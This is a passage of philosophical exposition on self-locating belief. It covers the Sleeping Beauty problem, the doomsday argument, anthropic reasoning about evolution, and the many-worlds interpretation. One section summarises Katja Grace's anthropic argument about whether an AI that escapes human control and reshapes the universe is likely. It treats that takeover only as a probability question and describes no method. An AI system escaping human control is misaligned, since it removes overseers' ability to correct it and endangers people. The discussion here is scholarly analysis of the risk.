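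Beauty can predict all of this on Sunday. Thirders also violate the Reflection Principle in the original story, but Conitzer considers this case worse because Beauty stays awake and forgets nothing between seeing the coin and hearing the day.

Conitzer considers a repair in which Beauty treats her present awakening as a random draw from all the awakenings she actually has. She is then certain to see heads if both coins landed heads, but has only a 1/2 chance of seeing it if they differ, so her credence in a match after seeing heads is (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8) = 1/2. The repair also handles the fly, because the fly is equally likely to appear on a randomly drawn awakening after heads or tails.

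A defender of the strict thesis cannot use it, however. In the original story, a randomly drawn awakening is certain to be Monday's after heads and has a 1/2 chance of being Monday's after tails. Hearing that it is Monday therefore raises Beauty's credence in heads to 2/3, as on Lewis's view.

### Today's coin

Titelbaum gave double-halfers a further problem in *An Embarrassment for Double-Halfers* (2012). The researchers toss the usual coin on Monday night and another fair coin on Tuesday, but the second toss has no effect. Beauty wakes up, unsure of the day. Titelbaum asks how confident she should be that *today's* coin will land heads.

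| Beauty's situation | Halfer's credence | Thirder's credence | Probability that today's coin lands heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's coin lands heads; it is Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Monday's coin lands tails; it is Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Monday's coin lands tails; it is Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The halfer's answer is 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 5/8, and the thirder's is 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/2. Even if the researchers let Beauty toss the coin herself, a halfer would have to be more confident of heads than of tails.

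Lewisian halfers also give 5/8, but they already accept a credence of 2/3 in heads for a fair coin on Monday night. The result is a bigger problem for double halfers, since many of them want Beauty's credence in a fair toss to stay at 1/2 throughout. It does not contradict the thesis, because "Today's coin lands heads" is a self-locating claim and the thesis concerns only credences in claims about the world. Builes grants that the objection is strong against double halfers who want their credences to match known chances, but he holds the view for other reasons.

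Pust replied in *No Double-Halfer Embarrassment* (2023) that known chances do not settle the answer. Beauty knows that today's coin is fair, which suggests 1/2. But she also knows the chances for the whole experiment. There is a 1/2 chance that she wakes only once and that day's coin lands heads, a 1/4 chance that she wakes twice and only Tuesday's coin lands heads, and a 1/4 chance that no coin lands heads on a day she is awake. If she is equally likely to be at either awakening in the second case, these chances suggest 5/8.

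When two bodies of information about chances conflict, the usual advice is to rely on the more specific one. Pust argues that neither is more specific here, because one concerns a toss within an experiment and the other concerns an experiment. If he is right, the chances support neither 1/2 nor 5/8, and the double halfer has no more reason to be embarrassed than the thirder.

*A double-halfer embarrassment* (Ackermans 2025) replies that the calculation for 5/8 assumes what thirders deny. The calculation starts from a credence of 1/2 that Monday's coin lands heads, but Beauty has evidence about that coin. Because she is awake, she can rule out that today is Tuesday and Monday's coin landed heads. She has no such evidence about today's coin, so a thirder can reject the calculation for 5/8 and keep the one for 1/2. A double halfer has to keep the calculation for 5/8 and reject the one for 1/2,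 and Ackermans knows of no argument for doing so.

This answer depends on treating "I am awake today" as evidence that Beauty could have lacked. Pust has argued elsewhere that nobody can conditionalize on such essentially temporal claims. Ackermans replies that one can compare what it is rational to believe with and without the evidence, even if no one moves from one state to the other. To show what Beauty would believe without the evidence, Ackermans imagines her asleep and dreaming.

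### Beauty's dream

In the 2026 paper, Ackermans uses the dream against Lewisian halfers, who reject the strict thesis but can accept Bradley's narrower one. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream early on Monday and another early on Tuesday, however the coin lands. She knows she is dreaming and can reason normally, but she doesn't know which day it is.

Her dream has nothing to do with the coin, so her credence in heads should still be 1/2. A Lewisian halfer should agree, since on that view only new relevant evidence should change her credence. But while she dreams there are four possibilities, because it could be Monday (H1) or Tuesday (H2) after heads, or either day after tails. Her credence of 1/2 in heads is divided between H1 and H2, so P(H1) must be less than 1/2.

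The researchers then wake her, which rules out H2. It was already true, a moment earlier, that they were going to wake her that day, so this is a discovery in Bradley's sense and she should conditionalize:

P(heads | awake) = P(H1) / (P(H1) + 1/2).

This is less than 1/2 whenever P(H1) is less than 1/2. If we also assume that the dreaming Beauty thinks Monday and Tuesday equally likely and treats the day as independent of the coin, then P(H1) is 1/4 and the answer is 1/3.

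The argument does not refute the narrower thesis. Between Sunday and the dream, Beauty's beliefs about the day only mutate, and her credence in heads stays the same. It changes when she discovers that she is awake, which the narrower thesis allows. But the halfer must give up the answer of 1/2 on waking, which was much of the reason for wanting the thesis.

Double halfers can escape by giving all of H2's credence to H1 when Beauty wakes. Ackermans finds this counterintuitive and compares it to a case in which you have no idea which day of June it is. Someone tosses a coin and, unless it is June 1, will kill you in five seconds if it lands heads. If you survive, you should be almost sure it landed tails, but the double halfer's kind of update would leave your credence in tails at 1/2. This comparison is weaker than it looks because there is only one toss and its date is a fact about the world.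 Your survival therefore rules out whole worlds, and the Halfer Rule also makes you nearly certain of tails. Beauty's two dreams, by contrast, take place in the same world.

A Lewisian halfer's best reply is that a dreaming Beauty is a different case. The halfer could argue that the norms of rationality apply only to people who are awake, though Ackermans points out that philosophers apply them to teams of scientists and to artificial intelligence, which are never awake. The halfer could also say that the original Beauty doesn't dream. But then whether her credence in heads should be 1/2 or lower would depend on a dream that carried no information about the coin. Anyone who thinks that credences should depend only on evidence has to reject this. Others could say that the order in which Beauty gains and loses information matters. But even a dreamless Beauty can work out what she would have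 believed after a dream, and it is unclear why she should not believe it anyway.

### Schwarz's average

Schwarz's defence of Lewisian halfing gives a reason why the order might matter. He asks which updating plan Beauty should adopt on Sunday to make her later beliefs as accurate as possible. If the coin lands tails, the same plan fixes her beliefs on both Monday and Tuesday, because the researchers reset her mind in between. Schwarz calls this doxastic fission, and he averages the accuracy of her beliefs over the two awakenings, giving each equal weight. On this measure, the best plan is to give heads probability 1/2 on waking and, by ordinary conditionalization, 2/3 after hearing that it is Monday.

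Schwarz agrees with thirders about what Beauty's evidence supports, but defends 1/2 as the best she can do given that she may lose information. He therefore has to give up the principle that people should always proportion their beliefs to their present evidence.

Ackermans also shows that the averaging rule is sensitive to details that should not matter. In Schwarz's version of the story, the researchers erase Beauty's memory of Monday only after tails. In Lewis's version, they also erase it after heads. She then wakes on Wednesday with her Sunday plan still in force, so the average has to include Wednesday, and the rule gives heads a probability of 1/3. In Elga's version, where she also forgets Tuesday, it gives 3/7. The problem is worse if, after tails, she wakes on a million days, forgets each one, and immediately learns the date on all but the first two. On either of those two days,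 the rule makes her 99.9998 percent confident of heads.

Ackermans repairs the rule by averaging only over awakenings that Beauty can't tell apart. The repaired rule again gives 1/2 in every version, and 2/3 once she hears that it is Monday. It also gives 1/3 if she dreams, so a Lewisian halfer who accepts it has a principled reason to treat the dream as a different case.

But the repaired rule takes only Beauty's next update into account. She knows on Sunday that the researchers will tell her on Monday what day it is, and that her credence on waking will determine what she believes after that. If she gives equal weight to the accuracy of her beliefs before and after the announcement, and measures accuracy by squared distance, the best credence in heads on waking is about 0.42. The exact figure depends on the weighting and the measure. A halfer could still count only the next update, but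 would then have to explain why accuracy matters before the announcement and not after it.

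## What does the thesis change in arguments about extinction, AI and many worlds?

Beauty's coin determines how many times she wakes. Some larger arguments use our own place among people, planets or universes to estimate how many there are. Two principles for doing this give conflicting answers, and the strict thesis conflicts with both.

### Two assumptions about observers

Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of all observers who actually exist, or of a narrower reference class, such as all humans. Under the self-indication assumption, which its supporters normally add to self-sampling, your existence is a reason to favor hypotheses on which more observers exist.

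*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom 2012) compares the two using a story in which God tosses a coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room. You know all this, and then you discover that your room is one of the first ten.

With self-sampling alone, your credence in heads starts at 1/2. Discovering that you are in one of the first ten rooms raises it to 100/101, because everyone is in those rooms after heads but only 1 percent of people are after tails. If you add self-indication, you start out thinking tails is 100 times as likely as heads, and the same discovery raises your credence in heads to 1/2.

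| Principle | Credence in heads before learning the room | Credence in heads afterwards | Matching view of Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling alone | 1/2 | 100/101 | Lewisian halfer |
| Self-sampling with self-indication | 1/101 | 1/2 | Thirder |
| Halpern-Tuttle rule | 1/2 | 1/2 | Double halfer |

Only the bottom row satisfies the strict thesis. Somebody occupies each of the first ten rooms however the coin lands, so learning that you are in one of them is purely self-locating information and should not change your credence in heads.

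The thesis does not settle what that credence should initially be. It concerns learning, and nobody learns that they exist after being unsure of it. Someone could accept the thesis, start at 1/101 because of self-indication, and stay there after seeing the room number. To rule this out, a defender needs the further claim that purely self-locating evidence never supports one hypothesis about the world over another, even if the person has always had that evidence. Meacham's version of the rule includes this claim, because it starts from the credences a person ought to have with no evidence.

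### Doomsday

The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie applied self-sampling to the future of humanity. Suppose either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live, and you give each hypothesis a credence of 1/2. You then learn that you are roughly the 100 billionth human to be born. If you are a random human, the probability of having that birth rank is 1 in 200 billion on the first hypothesis and 1 in 200 trillion on the second. Your rank is 1,000 times as likely on the first hypothesis, so your credence in it should rise to about 99.9 percent. Even someone who started out 95 percent confident of the larger number would end up about 98 percent confident of the smaller one.

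Self-indication cancels the shift because it makes the larger population 1,000 times as likely as the smaller before you consider your rank. Learning your rank then makes the two equally likely again.

Under the strict thesis there is no shift to cancel. Humanity has a 100 billionth member on both hypotheses, so learning that you are that person rules out neither of them. Bradley's narrower thesis allows the shift, because your birth rank never changes and learning it is a discovery. Bradley defends the doomsday argument. In his simplest version, a fair coin determines whether the universe contains one person or two. If you learn that you are the first, your credence that there is only one should rise from 1/2 to 2/3. He thinks Beauty should have the same credence in heads when she learns that it is Monday.

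Bradley points out that in the two-person version of the argument, you only have to give some credence, however small, to being the second person if there are two. You don't have to think every rank equally likely. The argument also isn't biased towards small populations, because a high rank would be evidence for a large one. In his example, the expected population is 1.5 before you know your rank, about 1.33 if you learn you are first, and 2 if you learn you are second.

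The statistician Radford Neal thinks the conclusion is absurd anyway. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), he objects that it depends on who belongs to the reference class, which is not a fact about humanity's prospects. He also reverses the argument. If you knew that an asteroid was about to kill everyone, you would know that you were among the last seven billion humans to die. By the same reasoning, you should then suspect that historians have greatly exaggerated how many people lived before you. A follower of the strict thesis avoids this result as easily as the original one.

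Bradley's main objection to self-indication is Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher case. Physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between two theories, one of which implies 1,000 times as many observers as the other. A philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary, since self-indication already makes the theory with more observers almost certain. The strict thesis seems to avoid this conclusion too, but only if we ignore most of what the philosopher knows.

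### A universe full of details

Real people know much more about themselves than that they exist. Neal's proposal, full non-indexical conditioning, is to conditionalize on all of this knowledge in the form "someone with exactly these memories exists", without adding that you are that person. Followers of the Halpern-Tuttle rule treat evidence about the world in the same way. With two awakenings, Beauty's credence in heads moved towards 1/3 when she conditionalized on trivial details, like a fly in the room. The effect grows with the number of observers.

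Suppose a hypothesis implies that there are *N* observers, whose details vary independently, and that each has probability *e* of having exactly your evidence. The probability that none of them has it is (1 − *e*)^*N*, so

P(someone has your evidence) = 1 − (1 − *e*)^*N*.

While *N* is much smaller than 1/*e*, this is approximately *N* × *e*, which means that ten times as many observers make your evidence ten times as likely. Once *N* is much larger than 1/*e*, someone almost certainly has your evidence and adding observers makes no difference. If *e* is one in a million, for example:

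| Number of observers | Probability that someone has your evidence | Factor by which ten times as many observers would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 9.96 |
| 100,000 | 0.095 | 6.64 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.632 | 1.58 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.99995 | 1.00 |

For a human being, *e* is far smaller than one in a million. Neal supposes that each of the brain's 100 billion neurons stores one bit, which allows about 10^30,000,000,000 different sets of memories. His generous upper estimate for the number of observers in the observable universe is 10^42. So in any universe remotely like the one we can see, a strict follower of the thesis who uses all her evidence favors hypotheses with more observers almost exactly as much as someone who accepts self-indication. She is as presumptuous as the philosopher, but she has not violated the thesis, because "someone has these memories" is a claim about the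 world.

Her answer also depends on how much of her evidence she counts. In one of Neal's examples, you are a subject in an experiment with anywhere from 1 to 20 subjects, each number equally likely. Everyone tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you conditionalize only on the fact that some subject got this sequence, having 20 subjects becomes about seven times as likely as having one. If you also include your hair color, your school and your opinion of rice pudding, it becomes 20 times as likely. Neal considers the second answer correct, and thinks you should always include everything you know.

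The doomsday argument still fails on this approach. The additional people on the larger hypothesis are all born later, so none of them could be the 100 billionth human, and they don't make it more likely that someone has your memories and your birth rank. But suppose you have forgotten your birth rank and are then told it. Before you are told, you should think a total of 200 trillion humans is 1,000 times as likely as a total of 200 billion. Afterward, you should again think the two totals equally likely. The thesis permits this large change because you have learned that a person with your memories was born 100 billionth. Someone who can identify herself by a description almost never learns anything purely self-locating, so the thesis rarely constrains her.

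Neal defends some of this presumption. If two theories agree about the size of the universe but differ over how common life is, he thinks favoring the one with more life may well be justified. He reaches no verdict on theories that differ about size. He also doesn't claim that his method works in a universe so vast that every possible set of memories occurs somewhere. In such a universe, "someone has this evidence" would be true whatever the evidence was, so a person who followed the method strictly could learn nothing from any experiment.

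### Evolution and AI

Evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, and the philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec have argued that engineers should therefore be able to produce it too. This argument mattered more in 2012, when there was much less direct evidence about what engineers can build. Shulman and Bostrom examine a flaw in the argument: all evolved beings who consider it will find that intelligence evolved on their planet, however unlikely that was.

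Shulman and Bostrom compare two hypotheses: that human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life, and that it evolves on only one such planet in 10^1000. If the two were equally likely beforehand, self-indication makes the first 10^1000 times as likely as the second. Other evidence would hardly matter. Even if it favored the second hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, they note, a believer in self-indication should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent on the first.

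Self-sampling gives no such boost. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, all of them come from planets where intelligence evolved, on either hypothesis. So Shulman and Bostrom look for evidence that this selection effect does not guarantee. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses separately evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows and elephants also became intelligent outside the human line. Observers could have evolved without other intelligent animals around them, so finding such animals is some evidence that these abilities are not hard to evolve. This evidence rules out many ways intelligence might be hard to evolve, but not all.

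The strict thesis, together with the claim about evidential support, blocks the step from "I exist" to easy evolution if the universe is large enough to contain intelligent life on both hypotheses. But it also threatens to rule out the evidence from octopuses. In a large enough universe, some observers share their planet with clever octopuses however rare such animals are, and learning that we are among those observers would be purely self-locating. Someone who accepts the strict thesis can recover the octopus evidence by conditionalizing on everything she knows, as Neal does. But then she also recovers the factor of 10^1000, because easy evolution produces that many times more chances for someone to have exactly her evidence.

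Katja Grace used self-indication to argue about what AI will do after people have built it. She started from what the economist Robin Hanson calls the Great Filter, which is whatever stops almost every star from giving rise to a civilization that spreads visibly through space. In *SIA doomsday*, Grace (2010) argued that much of the filter probably lies ahead of us, because self-indication favors hypotheses with more observers in our position, and there are many more of them if most civilizations fail after reaching our stage than if most fail before it.

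In *SIA says AI is no big threat*, also from 2010, she applied this to an AI that escapes human control and reshapes the reachable universe. Nobody seems to have built one in our part of the universe so far. If we are about to build one, we are the first civilization there to get this far, and the whole filter is behind us. Suppose a region has a million planets. One of them might reach our stage if the filter comes early, and all of them might if it comes late. Self-indication then favors a late filter by a million to one, and a late filter means that something stops us before such an AI can spread. This is not very reassuring, because what stops us could be another catastrophe.

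With self-sampling alone, the conclusion depends on whether AIs belong to the reference class. If they do, we should not expect the takeover, because it would create so many AIs that our being human would be surprising. If they do not, the doomsday argument implies that we should expect it.

The strict thesis, again combined with the claim about evidential support, blocks Grace's million-to-one step and both self-sampling arguments. It does not block her more modest point that the empty sky makes a takeover less likely, because the emptiness of the sky is a fact about the world. As with evolution, though, a strict follower who includes all her memories can still take the million-to-one step.

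Shulman and Bostrom doubt that Grace's argument works on its own assumptions. If we give even a small credence to the possibility that advanced civilizations could run enormous numbers of simulated minds with experiences like ours, self-indication would make us nearly certain that we are simulated. Our observations of the galaxy would then be a poor guide to whether real civilizations spread through space.

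### Many worlds

In the many-worlds, or Everett, interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each on its own branch of the universe. In *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation* (2014), the philosopher of physics Emily Adlam uses the strict thesis to argue that no experiment could support this interpretation. If it is true, she argues, seeing a result tells you only which branch you are on. That information is purely self-locating, so by the thesis it should not change your credence in any theory of physics. If she is right, the experiments that led physicists to accept quantum mechanics do not support its many-worlds version.

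Adlam defends the first premise by comparing branching with duplication. A person who has been copied and then looks around learns only which copy she is. She could learn more only if a non-physical self had entered one of the bodies and left the other without a mind. Adlam bases the second premise, which is the thesis itself, partly on the rules of Halpern and Meacham and partly on the consequences of not using them. If people conditionalize over positions instead of whole worlds, their credence in theories with ever more duplicates keeps growing, however implausible those theories were at first.

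The argument is most convincing for a physicist who is already sure that the universe branches. Suppose she gives equal credence to two many-worlds theories, which assign a particular result weights of 0.9 and 0.1, where the weight is the number physicists ordinarily treat as the result's probability. When she sees that result, the usual calculation would raise her credence in the first theory to 0.9. Under the strict thesis, her credence stays at 1/2, because the result occurs on some branch in both theories.

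The thesis does not apply to a physicist who is unsure whether the universe branches. When she sees a result, she learns something about the world, namely that this result happened somewhere, which a theory with only one result per measurement did not guarantee. Adlam grants that we cannot tell whether our own results are purely self-locating, and counts this as part of the theory's problem. But this physicist can still use the Halpern-Tuttle rule to update her beliefs. Suppose the single-result theory gives each of two results a probability of 1/2. Whichever one she sees, the odds in favor of many worlds double, and after 20 such measurements they have grown about a million times. Under this rule, then, every result confirms the many-worlds theory, which is no better for physics than if none did.

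Bradley's narrower thesis also leaves the question open. He thinks branching needs its own updating rule, because nobody can express the claim "I am on this branch" before the branches exist.

### Credences that nobody has to have

In a later paper, *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) gives a more general reason to keep self-locating information out of science. She distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. If you wake without an alarm and wonder what time it is, some biological process determined when you woke, and your credences should reflect how that process works. She calls this uncertainty superficially self-locating. Uncertainty is purely self-locating if one world contains several observers with identical experiences and you don't know which of them you are. No process placed you in one of them instead of another, so your credences have nothing to reflect.

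Adlam concludes that any consistent division of credence among these observers is rational. To show that betting cannot narrow the choice, she imagines five copies of a person who are randomly assigned the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, then kept in a coma for a year and fed in proportion to their numbers. When they wake, each must bet on her own number. Copies who want the largest total winnings should all bet on 1, since two of them will be right. But copies who care about each other in proportion to body mass should all bet on 10. Adlam thinks their credences only express whom they care about, which rationality does not determine.

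If so, a theory of physics cannot require a particular credence in being at one position rather than another, and learning your position cannot be evidence for or against the theory. Adlam therefore accepts the Relevance-Limiting Thesis for purely self-locating information, and recommends rules like Halpern's and Meacham's that keep credences about the world separate. This argument is more a reason for caution than a proof. It would also allow Schoenfield's Beauty to ignore the fairy, though it seems that seeing one should make her more confident that she was blessed.

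Adlam's view goes further than the thesis when applied to the simulation hypothesis, the claim that we are living in a computer simulation. People often argue that if most minds with your experiences are simulated, you probably are too. The thesis does not block this inference, because "I am simulated" is a self-locating claim when the world contains both simulated and unsimulated minds. Combined with the claim about evidential support, the thesis can block the use of self-indication to argue that the world contains many simulations. Adlam rejects the inference from most minds being simulated to your probably being simulated. On her view, even if you knew that simulated copies of you vastly outnumbered the original, you could rationally be confident that you were the original, or equally confident that you were not.

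However, Adlam's argument applies only to observers with identical experiences. She includes the doomsday argument among its targets, but people born at different points in history do not have identical experiences. For simulated minds that differ from yours, she replies that you can ask directly whether your experiences are compatible with being simulated, without counting other minds.
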